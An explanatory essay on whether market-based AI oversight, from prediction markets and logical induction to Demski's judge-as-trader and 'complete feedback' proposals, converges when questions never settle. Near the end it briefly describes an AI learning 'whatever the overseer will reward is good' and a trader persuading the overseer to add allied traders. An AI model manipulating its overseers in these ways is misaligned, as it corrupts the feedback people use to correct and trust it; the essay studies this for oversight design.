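# Whether market-based AI oversight converges when questions never resolve

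## Contracts, prices and what resolution does

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a claim turns out to be true. Traders buy if they think the claim is more likely than the price implies and sell if they think it is less likely, and outsiders read the price as a forecast. Platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi now handle billions of dollars of these bets a month, mostly on sport, crypto prices and elections, according to an analysis in Asterisk (2026).

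AI safety researchers have borrowed the idea for supervising AI systems. A supervisor will often face a question too hard or too long to judge alone, such as whether a piece of code hides a flaw or whether a plan is safe. Several proposals hand such questions to a group of AI systems that bet or argue, and take the number they arrive at as the answer. An ordinary prediction market pays the winners once the outcome is known, but nobody ever learns the answers to many of a supervisor's questions. Economists, logicians and computer scientists disagree about how the number behaves in that case and whether it still means anything.

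### The $1 contract

A YES contract pays $1 if a claim settles as true and nothing if it settles as false. A NO contract does the reverse. According to Polymarket's documentation page *Positions & Tokens*, anyone can exchange $1 for one YES and one NO, or exchange such a pair for $1. Exactly one of the two contracts will pay, so the pair is worth $1 whether the claim is true or false. The platform keeps $1 locked up for each pair.

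This also keeps the sum of the two prices close to $1. If YES traded at $0.60 and NO at $0.45, a trader could create pairs for $1 each, sell the halves for a total of $1.05, and repeat until the gap closed.

Now suppose YES costs $0.40. The buyer gains $0.60 if the claim is true and loses $0.40 if it is false. A buyer who gives the claim probability p therefore expects to make 0.60p − 0.40(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.40. Buying makes sense for anyone whose probability is above 0.40, and NO at $0.60 makes sense for anyone below it. The price sits where the two groups balance, and that is the basic reason for reading it as a probability. (Real markets show two prices, the bid and the ask, and people usually take the midpoint.)

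How close the price comes to traders' average belief depends on how they bet. Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) shows that the two can differ widely. If traders have equal budgets and care only about expected profit, each puts everything on the favoured side. At a price of $0.70, the market then clears only if 70% of them buy YES. Those buyers could believe anything from 0.70 to 1, and the rest anything from 0 to 0.70, so the average belief could lie anywhere between 0.49 and 0.91. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that the price is usually close to the average belief across a broad class of models. Much depends on risk aversion: cautious traders bet more the further their beliefs are from the price, so the size of the disagreement affects the price.

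### One trade, with numbers

A trader who wants to buy needs a seller, and on an obscure claim there may be none. A market maker solves this problem by always quoting a price and taking the other side of every trade. It can be a person or firm holding a stock of both contracts, or a formula. The most important formula here is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed.

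A scoring rule determines how much a forecaster is paid, given their report and the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who reports probability r receives b × ln(r) if the claim is true and b × ln(1 − r) if it is false, plus a constant, where b sets the size of the stakes. Forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they believe. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, extended this rule to a sequence of forecasters. Anyone may replace the current report with a new one and collect the payment for it if they cover the payment due to the previous reporter. The sponsor therefore pays only the difference between the payments for the last report and the opening one, however many people take part.

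The same rule works as a shop selling contracts, in the form that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) sets out. Let Y and N be the numbers of YES and NO contracts sold so far. Then:

price of YES = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trade costs whatever it adds to C.

If b is 100 and no contracts have been sold, YES starts at $0.50. Ann thinks the claim is 70% likely, so she buys YES until the price reaches $0.70. This takes about 84.7 contracts and costs her $51.08, or roughly $0.60 each, because the price rises as she buys. Ben thinks the claim is closer to 60% likely. He buys about 44.2 NO contracts for $15.42, which lowers the price of YES to $0.60.

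| | Moves the price | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 to 0.70 | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Ben | 0.70 to 0.60 | −$15.42 | +$28.77 |
| Market maker | | −$18.23 | +$22.31 |

Ann's expected profit, by her own estimate, is about $8.23, and it would be lower if she stopped short of 0.70 or went past it. The market maker can lose at most 100 × ln(2), or $69.31, and accepts that risk to attract traders to a question they would otherwise ignore.

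### What resolution does

Holders receive none of the gains in the table until resolution, the event that settles the claim and fixes what each of them is paid. Before that, Ann has spent $51.08 and owns some contracts.

Resolution moves money from traders who were wrong to traders who were right, which changes later prices. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes this effect for traders who follow the Kelly rule, betting the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. The market price then equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Each trader's wealth is multiplied by (own belief ÷ price) if the claim proves true, and by (1 − own belief) ÷ (1 − price) if it proves false. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, with each trader's share of the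 money as the prior probability that the trader is right.

In one simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, most of the money belonged to traders who put its probability near two thirds. The price moved only because money changed hands. Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved that, for any sequence of outcomes, the market's total error, measured by log loss, exceeds that of its best trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. For a trader who starts with 1%, that is about 4.6, however many rounds there are. Both results require the events to resolve. Without outcomes, no money would have changed hands in the simulation, and the price would have stayed at its opening level.

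Resolution also gives traders a reason to think about the claim instead of about each other. Ann moved the price to her own belief because her payment depended on the truth. If she had planned to sell the next day, the next buyer's opinion would have mattered instead. Polymarket's documentation also includes this case, in which a trader buys YES at $0.40, sells at $0.70 and keeps $0.30 whether or not the claim is true. In a market that will settle, the next buyer has to consider the settlement too, so guesses about what that buyer will pay stay fairly close to guesses about the claim. If no settlement is coming, the two can diverge.

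Polymarket resolves each market under written rules. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, and the outcome stands if nobody objects within two hours. A first objection leads to a new proposal, and a second leads to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. A disputed case takes four to six days. The contract therefore pays according to the result of this procedure, which is meant to match what happened but may not.

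### Three proposals for overseeing AI

The most direct proposal is a betting market with AI traders. An overseer gives several models money and lets them gather information and trade on a claim such as "this research plan is safe to carry out". A model that has spotted a flaw can profit by betting against the plan, so the overseer doesn't need to know where to look. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested the mechanism on claims that do settle. Three language models traded under the logarithmic rule, with b effectively at 100, and their private clues jointly determined the answer. The median market gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.91, but only 0.5 on the hardest puzzle, which is no better than chance. The claim about the research plan is harder to settle, because if the overseer rejects the plan, nobody learns how it would have gone, and if it goes ahead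 without visible harm, that may have been luck.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Evan Hubinger's proposal *AI safety via market making* is closely related. One model predicts what a human judge will end up believing, a second model produces the argument that would move the judge furthest from that prediction, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The predictor acts as the market maker and the arguer as the trader. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which implements the method with language models, presents it as an incentive-based alternative to adjudication. An overseer might use either method to assess whether a model's account of its own risks is fair. No later event settles that question, so the judge's opinion has to be used in place of an outcome.

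A trader ensemble is a set of programs, often very simple ones, that bet with limited budgets. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) traces the idea to markets designed by Barbu and Lay, in which each trader consists only of a budget and a betting function. Programs whose bets pay off gain influence over the price. The logical inductor, a theoretical procedure for pricing mathematical sentences, belongs to the same family. An overseer could use an ensemble to estimate whether a published safety result would hold up if someone repeated the experiment, though usually nobody will.

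In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) describe the common difficulty as one of pricing information. A scoring rule can do this if the truth will eventually be known. Otherwise a buyer or an evaluator has to set the price, and that person usually knows less than the system supplying the information.

### Claims that never settle

A claim is unresolved if it never reaches an agreed settlement. This can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

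Some claims will settle, but only after decades. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the score that the United States will receive in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 as a model of a well-posed question. The answer will be clear, but suppose a contract on that score trades at $0.90 and a trader is certain it will pay $1. The profit is ten cents after some 24 years, or about 0.44% a year. Traders therefore have little reason to correct the price unless the platform pays interest on holdings, as Polymarket does in some markets at a variable rate of 4%. A claim that depends on a replication too expensive for anyone to fund could take as long to settle, or longer.

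Other claims can settle in one direction only. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, give the example "Bob will die", which events can confirm but never refute, and its opposite, "Bob is immortal", for which the reverse is true. A market can still handle these claims. The contract on Bob's immortality pays its $1 at once, and the holder must return it if Bob dies. "This AI system will never sabotage its overseers" can also be refuted but never confirmed, though each year without observed sabotage is some evidence for it.

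Some claims are undecidable, meaning that the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute them. A market that pays when somebody finds a proof prices the chance of a proof rather than the truth of the claim. Checking more cases doesn't solve this. The statement "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it holds among the numbers up to ten, because ten qualifies, and among the numbers up to a million, because a million does. Every such partial check returns "true". Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that once sentences nest "there is" and "for every" four layers deep, no computable payout scheme approaches the right value for all of them. Questions about security can approach this depth. For example, "for every safeguard there is some attack that no later patch will stop" has three layers.

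Vague and value-laden claims fail to resolve because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the answer. Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor, ambiguous question. The usual fix is to substitute a definite claim, which for the research plan might be "no incident report within twelve months". The substitute can be resolved, but it is a different claim, and a plan could meet it while doing harm that nobody reports.

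Finally, a claim can be void, for example because the game it concerned was cancelled or its wording didn't cover what happened. Metaculus allows questions to end as annulled or ambiguous, and voters in a Polymarket dispute can choose "Unknown / 50-50", according to the Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*. Traders who expect such an outcome will adjust their prices for it. If a trader thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true but sees a 30% chance of a 50-50 split, YES is worth 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50, or $0.78. An overseer who bets on what would happen if a plan went ahead voids the claim by rejecting the plan.

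### Stopping, stopping elsewhere and being right

Asking whether a market "works" on questions that never resolve conflates three properties. Convergence means the price moves less and less and approaches a limit. Uniqueness means the limit doesn't depend on how much money each trader had or the order in which they traded. Soundness means the limit matches the truth, or the judgment that the best available evidence supports.

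Soundness has that second half because a single outcome can make a reasonable price look bad. One of Kalshi's big misses listed in the Asterisk analysis was a contract on whether German COVID cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it settled as YES. The price was badly wrong about the outcome, but it may have been defensible given what anyone could have known at the time.

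A market's price can converge to a value the evidence doesn't support, even with only two traders. In the market of Beygelzimer and colleagues, the price is the wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks a research plan is 90% likely to be safe, Bob thinks 20%, and the evidence best supports Bob's estimate. If they have equal wealth, they trade once, at $0.55, and then stop. The question never resolves, so no contract pays out and the price stays there. If Alice had started with 80% of the money, the price would have stopped at $0.76, and with 10% it would have stopped at $0.27. The final price depends on how wealth was split at the start, and none of these prices matches the $0.20 that the evidence supports.

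Now the same pair bets on ten similar plans that do settle, and two prove safe. Regardless of the order of the outcomes, Alice ends with about a millionth of the money if they started with equal amounts, and about five millionths if she started with 80%. The price is $0.20 either way, so settlement has made it both unique and sound.

A unique limit would not have been enough on its own, because it may not be the right answer. If everyone knows that a claim will end in a 50-50 split, its price goes to $0.50 from any starting point, whether the claim is true or false. *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets* (2021), which builds a market out of trading programs, has one mathematical condition that prices approach a limit and a separate condition that the limit lies within a small error of the right answer.

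Traders less stubborn than Alice and Bob might learn from the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues cover a simple version of this, in which each trader's working belief is a blend of a private opinion and the market price. The price then becomes an average of the private opinions, each weighted by the trader's wealth times their self-confidence, meaning the share of the blend they give their own opinion. Suppose Alice and Bob again have equal money, but Alice trusts only herself while Bob puts three quarters of his weight on the market. The price stops at $0.76, just as it would if both trusted only themselves and Alice had four times Bob's wealth.

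## The view that prices settle without a verdict

The price in Alice and Bob's market stopped moving because neither of them ever changed their mind. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proved that the price of an unresolved claim also settles when traders keep finding new arguments and reacting to each other, as long as no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited money from the market while risking a limited amount. The price can't, for example, wander between $0.30 and $0.70 forever. The proof doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

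The paper is about uncertainty in mathematics. A person can know which program a computer is running and still not know its output, because the calculation is too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, since it requires anything that follows from known facts to be as certain as the facts themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a procedure that a computer could run in principle and that would give sensible probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone had proved or refuted them. They called such a procedure a logical inductor.

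### A market in sentences

Every sentence has a YES contract, and a slow process publishes theorems day by day. On day n it might publish every sentence with a proof of at most n characters from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. The logical inductor is the market maker, so each day it posts one price per sentence and must buy or sell at that price.

The traders are programs. A trader's order for the day is a function from prices to quantities, such as "buy 0.90 minus today's price". The order may depend on the whole price history, but the program must produce it in polynomial time, so on day n it may take n² or n⁵ steps, for example, but not 2ⁿ. The order must also change continuously with the price. To see why, suppose a trader buys the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below $0.50" at any price below $0.50 and sells it at $0.50 or above. That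 trader will buy or sell at every price. A trader that switches gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

Traders don't need an opinion about whether a sentence is true. For example, a trader might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, without knowing what the sentence means.

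### Measuring profit when nothing pays out

Some contracts will never pay, so Garrabrant and colleagues needed another way to say how well a trader is doing. They use "worlds". A world labels every sentence true or false, and each published theorem eliminates the worlds that contradict it by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". In any remaining world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash plus $1 for each contract on a sentence that is true there. (A trader that has sold contracts it didn't own owes $1 for each.)

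A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds not yet ruled out on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one contract a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could be losing $0.50 a day. Once it appears, every contract is worth $1 in all the worlds that remain possible, so the trader gains $0.50 a day. The trader is exploiting the market, because its possible loss stopped growing on the day of the proof and its gains grow without limit.

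A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. For example, if sentences A and B are both undecidable but "A or B" has a proof, a trader can buy ten contracts on A at $0.20 and ten on B at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even though none of the contracts will ever pay.

### How the prices get set

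The construction lists all polynomial-time traders and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, and so on. It shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than the copy's budget in some remaining world. Trader k joins on day k, and the construction multiplies the orders of its copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so traders further down the list count for less. The sum of all these orders is a single combined order, which is a function of the day's prices.

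The market maker then looks for prices at which the combined order gains nothing. If Alice's program orders (0.90 − price) contracts and Bob's orders (0.20 − price), the orders cancel at $0.55. If Alice's order counts four times as much as Bob's, they cancel at $0.76. Both prices match those in the earlier example, where the weights were the traders' wealth.

With many sentences and complicated orders, it takes a theorem to show that suitable prices exist. Consider the rule

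new price = old price + net order, cut off at 0 and 1.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders either place no net order on a sentence, or they want to buy at $1 or sell at $0, which can't make a profit in any world. The computer approximates such prices by trying fractions one after another until the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so the total gain over all days stays below $1.

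So no trader on the list exploits the market. If one did, its scaled-down copy would have unlimited gains. The other copies together can lose at most $2, so the combined order would have unlimited gains too. That is impossible, because the combined order can't gain even $1.

### Buying low and selling high

Suppose a claim will never be settled, and a trader repeatedly buys one contract when the price is below $0.40 and sells it when the price is above $0.60. Its first trades might go like this.

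| Day | Price | Trade | Cash afterwards | Value if false | Value if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $0.38 | buy | −$0.38 | −$0.38 | $0.62 |
| 57 | $0.64 | sell | $0.26 | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| 90 | $0.35 | buy | −$0.09 | −$0.09 | $0.91 |
| 300 | $0.61 | sell | $0.52 | $0.52 | $0.52 |
| 1,100 | $0.39 | buy | $0.13 | $0.13 | $1.13 |

Each round trip adds at least $0.20 in cash. The trader has at most $0.40 invested in its current contract, so after m round trips it is worth at least 0.20m − 0.40 dollars in every world. If the price kept making this trip forever, the trader's value would never fall below −$0.40 and would grow without limit. No trader can do that against a logical inductor, so the price eventually stops making the trip. The same argument works for $0.41 and $0.42, or for any other pair of fractions. A price that can't go back and forth forever between any two values has to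 approach a limit.

The full proof fixes two details of the trader's strategy. First, the trader has to act gradually, so it starts buying at $0.45 and holds a whole contract only once the price falls to $0.40. It sells in the same way, starting at $0.55, so each round trip earns at least $0.10. Second, it can hold no more than one contract at a time. Otherwise it might buy 10 during one dip, 100 during the next and 1,000 during the one after, and its potential losses would have no limit even though every batch made money.

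The trader can profit from the oscillation without foreseeing it, because it acts only on today's price and whether it is holding a contract, and it can wait as long as necessary for the next peak. The thresholds are part of the program, and the list contains a program for every pair of thresholds, so nobody has to know in advance which pair is right. Most of these programs do nothing, or get stuck with a contract they can never sell at a profit, which costs at most the price they paid.

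The argument depends on two conditions that real markets lack: the market maker always buys back at the posted price, and traders lose nothing by waiting. On an exchange, a trader who bought at $0.38 might find no buyer at $0.60, and could have earned interest on the money during the years in between.

### Doob's bound

The mathematician Joseph Doob had used the same trader decades earlier to study fair prices. A price is fair in this sense if it equals the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. Probability theorists call a process with this property a martingale. The probability that an ideal Bayesian assigns to a claim is a martingale when the average is weighted by the Bayesian's own probabilities.

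Against a fair price no strategy has a positive expected profit, and that includes buying below $0.40 and selling above $0.60. Every completed rise earns at least $0.20, and a purchase still open at the end loses at most $0.40. So

0.20 × (expected number of rises) − 0.40 ≤ 0,

and the expected number of rises from below $0.40 to above $0.60 is at most 2, however long the market runs.

Doob assumes that the price is fair. Garrabrant and colleagues assume only that no efficient program exploits it, and this weaker assumption gives a much looser bound. In their construction, the limits on the combined order imply that trader number k, with a budget of $1, can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. If the trader that looks for swings between $0.40 and $0.60 is the 20th on the list, its bound is about $6.3 million, enough for some 60 million round trips at $0.10 each. Convergence requires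 only a finite bound, but one this large doesn't help predict what the price will do this year.

### What the limit must satisfy

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that together they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. The prices of theorems converge to $1 and those of refutable sentences to $0. If A implies B, A's price ends no higher than B's, and if A and B exclude each other, the price of "A or B" ends at the sum of their prices. These relations between A and B also hold when both are undecidable.

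Coherence partly constrains the price of an unresolved claim by tying it to the prices of related claims. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the method isn't limited to mathematics, and that the basic facts could be the pixels of a webcam image. An overseer might include the claim "this research plan is safe", along with the rule that a safe plan causes no serious incident in its first year. If the publishing process then reports an incident, the price of "safe" has to go to zero. If no incident happens, the rule doesn't force the price to any particular value.

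The price of an undecidable sentence also can't converge to 0 or 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader with $1 could spend $0.50 on a contract once the price was below $0.50, $0.25 on another once it was below $0.25, and so on, buying contracts forever without spending more than $1 in total. Because the sentence can't be disproved, the worlds in which it is true are never ruled out. Each contract is worth $1 in those worlds, so the value of the trader's holdings there would grow without limit. The same argument, with the trader betting against the sentence, rules out a limit of 1.

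The limit is guaranteed to stay further from 0 for simpler sentences. If the shortest program that prints an unrefuted sentence is L bits long, the sentence's limit is at least C × 2^(−L), for some fixed positive number C. For a sentence that takes 100 bits, this minimum is C divided by about 10^30, so the guarantee rules out a limit of exactly 0 but allows one extremely close to it.

### Why a wrong price can last

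Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that its axioms never lead to a contradiction, but if it is consistent, the axioms can't prove it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's day-n price for "no proof of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction" approaches $1 as n increases. But the general sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is undecidable, so its price converges to a limit below $1, and the theory doesn't guarantee that this limit is close to $1.

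Suppose the price converges to $0.30. A trader convinced that the sentence is true buys one contract a day. After 1,000 days, the trader is up $700 in the worlds where it is true and down $300 in the worlds where it is false. Neither kind of world is ever ruled out, so the possible loss keeps growing and this isn't exploitation. A more careful believer might spend $30 on 100 contracts and stop, but that limits the possible gain to $70. Even the trader from the previous argument buys only once, because the price never falls below that trader's next threshold of $0.25. Traders can collect cash from an oscillating price before settlement, but they can profit from a steadily wrong price only at settlement.

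So the limiting price need not be right, and it isn't unique. To make the price of a chosen undecidable sentence end at $0.30, someone can add a trader to the construction that buys below $0.30, sells above it, and has far more weight than the others. If the price settled any lower, this trader would buy every day forever, and the combined order would have unlimited gains in the worlds where the sentence is true. The market maker prevents that, so the price has to end at $0.30. The result still satisfies the criterion, and the same method works for $0.90. The builder's choice of weights determines the final price, as the initial split of money did for Alice and Bob. This could be a reason to quote a range of prices for such sentences instead of a single number.

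Two logical inductors can also disagree for a long time about sentences that do get settled. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example with sentences of the form "the first inductor's price for this sentence on day n is below $0.50". The first inductor's day-n prices for these sentences approach $0.50. A second inductor, whose traders have enough time to calculate the first one's prices, correctly prices the false sentences near $0 and the true ones near $1. The two inductors' average price is therefore about $0.25 for the false sentences and $0.75 for the true ones. A trader can sell the false sentences, buy the true ones, and make about $0.25 each time one settles, so the average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor. An overseer who runs two trader ensembles and averages their prices could therefore end up with prices that are easier to exploit than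 those of either ensemble alone.

No program can calculate, in general, how long a price will take to converge. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day past a deadline when the price is still outside the margin. One search would always succeed, because a theorem has a proof and the price of a non-theorem converges to less than $1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide whether every sentence is a theorem, so no program can calculate these deadlines. If a price has stood at $0.70 for a year, an overseer has no general way to tell whether it has settled.

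### Objections to the criterion

The logical induction criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero, and the same holds for changes to any finite number of days. They describe the algorithm itself as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on one sentence that matters for a decision. An overseer has to decide about a particular claim on a particular day, and the theorem gives no guarantee for either.

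*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that a market would fail the logical induction criterion if it posted its limiting prices, the ones reached after infinite thought, every day from the start. This is surprising because one might expect those prices to pass any test of good reasoning.

The argument uses a tree of undecidable sentences. Level m has 2^m of them, one for each string of m zeros and ones, and exactly one is true. Their prices must add up to $1, or a trader could profit from the discrepancy, so at least one sentence costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. A trader works through the tree, each day selling what it bought the day before and putting $1 into the next sentence. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and can never be down more than $1. But at level 10 its dollar will at some point buy at least 1,024 contracts, and at level 20 more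 than a million. In the world where the sentence it holds that day is true, each of those contracts is worth $1. The trader's possible gains are therefore unlimited while its losses are capped at $1, so it exploits the market even though it never makes a cash profit.

The post concludes that the criterion is too strong, and that it constrains "the dance of the traders as they approach the limit" more than the limit itself. It suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to count unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other is to require that the trader's value grows to infinity in some world, rather than only spiking now and then as it does here. A reply to the post sketches an argument that the second change wouldn't help. A trader could buy longer and longer conjunctions, spending $0.50, then $0.25, then $0.125 and so on,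 with each conjunction cheap enough that the money buys at least one whole contract. If all the conjuncts are true, the trader's value grows without limit, again against constant prices. Some constant prices do satisfy another, unpublished criterion. Its developers say it adds little in practice, because a procedure that passes it no matter which theorems arrive also passes the original.

Convergence survives all of these changes. The trader who buys below $0.40 and sells above $0.60 ends up with cash in every world, and the value of its holdings grows without ever falling back by more than the cost of one contract. The guarantee that the prices of undecidable sentences stay away from $0 and $1 is less secure, because it relies on a different trader, who gets rich only in worlds where the sentence is true. If the market's limiting prices determined which worlds have positive probability,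 those worlds would have zero probability whenever the sentence's price ended at $0, and the trader's gains there wouldn't count.

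## The view that the judge is one more trader

The builder of a logical inductor can fix the price of an undecidable sentence at $0.30 by adding a heavily weighted trader that buys below $0.30 and sells above it. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thinks ordinary resolution works the same way, although this looks like a flaw in the theory. In Demski's picture, the judge is a trader with unlimited money who buys YES contracts at $1 if a claim is true and sells them at any price above $0 if it is false. On this view, a market can also have judges with less money and less extreme prices, which might help with claims that never get a final verdict.

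### Resolution as a trade

Suppose a trader bought YES at $0.40 and the claim turns out to be true. In Demski's version the judge offers $1 for the contract, so the trader sells and makes the same $0.60 as in an ordinary market. Someone who sold a YES contract they didn't own, also at $0.40, now has to buy one to deliver. Nobody will sell one for less than $1, so that person loses $0.60. If the claim is false, the judge's offers push the price to zero, so the buyer loses $0.40 and the seller keeps the $0.40.

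A softer judge might be a reviewer who reads a research plan, thinks it is probably unsafe, and offers to buy or sell YES at $0.30. Alice and Bob, from the earlier example, think the plan is 90% and 20% likely to be safe. Each has $100 and follows the Kelly rule, so they trade at $0.55. Alice ends up with about 141 YES contracts and Bob with about 141 NO contracts. No event will ever settle the claim, but if both cash out with the reviewer, Bob makes $0.25 on each contract and Alice loses $0.25.

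| | Alice has | Bob has | Their price for the next similar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | $100 | $100 | $0.55 |
| Reviewer trades at $0.30 | $65 | $135 | $0.43 |
| Judge rules the plan unsafe | $22 | $178 | $0.28 |

The reviewer's opinion moved the price about halfway to where a final ruling would have put it. The reviewer lost no money, because buying a YES at $0.30 and a NO at $0.70 costs $1, and the pair is worth $1. A soft judge also lets traders profit from a price that stays wrong without waiting for settlement. But if the plan is actually safe, the same trades move money to the wrong person.

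Alice might also refuse to cash out. She thinks the contracts are worth $0.90, so under the Kelly rule she would buy more at $0.30, raising her holding to about 185. If Bob still cashed out, the reviewer would be on the other side of her whole bet and would lose about $129 if someone later proved the plan safe, so it matters how much money a soft judge has.

Demski argues that a judge can safely have unlimited money if it never changes its mind. The process that publishes theorems in a logical inductor meets this condition. A reviewer whose price moved from $0.30 to $0.60 and back would lose $0.30 per contract to anyone who foresaw the change, and could lose it repeatedly. Demski thinks a trader that only enforces a minimum, such as "this sentence is worth at least $0.05", would also be safe, but not alongside the theorem publisher. If the publisher sold a refuted sentence for nothing while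 the other trader still paid $0.05 for it, anyone could buy from one and sell to the other forever. Demski describes the safety condition only informally. It has to be weaker than the logical induction criterion, because constant prices are safe but fail that criterion.

### Prediction and evidence at once

Textbook Bayesian reasoning distinguishes predictions, which come from hypotheses, from evidence, which comes from observations. Observing something raises its probability to 1. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that people often learn something without becoming certain of anything, and called his alternative radical probabilism.

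Demski uses prices to show that the two roles overlap. If Alice buys a contract at $0.40, she is predicting that its price will rise. If she later sells it to Bob at $0.70, his purchase is evidence that she was right. Bob is also making a prediction about later prices, just as Alice's purchase was also evidence about earlier ones. Demski calls anything that can play both roles a judgment. A final verdict is the special case in which someone buys a contract and keeps it forever, so the purchase is not a prediction.

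The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already asked how far a market can constrain prices without final verdicts. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, compares today's prices only with the prices that are possible tomorrow. If the prices are coherent, no trade across the two days is sure to profit. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $3 today, and tomorrow oranges will cost $1 and apples either $1 or $2. These prices are incoherent, because a trader can sell an orange today for $3, promising to deliver it tomorrow, and spend $2 of that on two apples. Tomorrow the trader can sell one apple for at least $1, buy the orange with that money, and keep the other apple and the remaining dollar.

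For a single contract priced in dollars, however, the test requires only that today's price lie between the lowest and highest prices possible tomorrow. Even the rule that the prices of two mutually exclusive claims must add up to the price of "one or the other" depends on everyone learning the truth at some point, which Skyrms calls "a much stronger assumption than anything that preceded it". So a market of judgments can be coherent in Skyrms's sense at almost any prices.

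Demski wants such a market because AI training works best where feedback is reliable, as in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, programming. On less precise questions, an argument for an answer may be about as trustworthy as the grader's opinion of the answer. A philosophical intuition, for example, can count against a theory, but it is too fallible to settle the matter, and a better argument might lead people to abandon the intuition. Demski wants AI systems to treat the argument and the grade as judgments that can correct each other.

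### Collectors and investors

In Demski's terms, a collector buys something because of what it is worth to them, while an investor buys it to resell at a higher price. Most traders fall somewhere in between.

The theorem publisher is a pure collector, since it pays $1 for proved sentences and never tries to make a profit. The trader from the convergence proof is an investor. What Demski calls Occam traders, which buy sentences with simple descriptions, are close to the theorem publisher. They make money when a simple sentence turns out to be provable, but they also buy simple sentences that nobody will ever prove, and on those sentences they act as a soft judge in favour of simplicity.

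Investors react to information quickly, but Demski points out that the value they pursue "must itself come from somewhere". If an AI company pays reviewers to bet on what they conclude from reading a plan, those reviewers are collectors. Other traders can then profit by predicting the reviewers' bets, so the price may reflect a review before it happens.

It isn't always clear which kind of trader a program is. One that buys a sentence below $0.03 and sells it above $0.05 could be enforcing an opinion about the sentence's value or exploiting swings in its price, and its orders would be the same either way. Demski doesn't expect a fully objective test, and thinks the answer will depend on whom the observer already trusts.

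### Letting the overseer add any trader

Demski proposes that an overseer should be able to insert any trader into the market, and calls this complete feedback. It would be a weak form of corrigibility. Corrigibility means that people can correct an AI system without it resisting.

Most AI training gives only partial feedback. In reinforcement learning, the system observes its surroundings and a reward, and must infer what earned the reward. One hypothesis is "helping the overseer is good", and another is "whatever the overseer will reward is good", which would favour manipulating the overseer. The second hypothesis predicts every reward, so no reward can count against it. With complete feedback, the overseer could add a trader that bets against the second hypothesis. This trader could also work out a harmful trader's orders each day and place the opposite ones to cancel the harmful trader's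 influence.

This is why Demski thinks complete feedback is necessary for safety, since without it some harmful hypotheses will always survive. Complete feedback isn't sufficient, because the overseer still has to recognize a harmful hypothesis and bet against it. Suppose one trader starts with a lot of money and buys the claim "the overseer should read this report". If the report persuades the overseer to add more traders who agree with it, those traders make up for the money it spent. Demski wants the system to distinguish legitimate feedback from feedback it obtained by manipulation, but overseers would have to use the same kind of feedback to train it to do so.

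### A market that never has to settle

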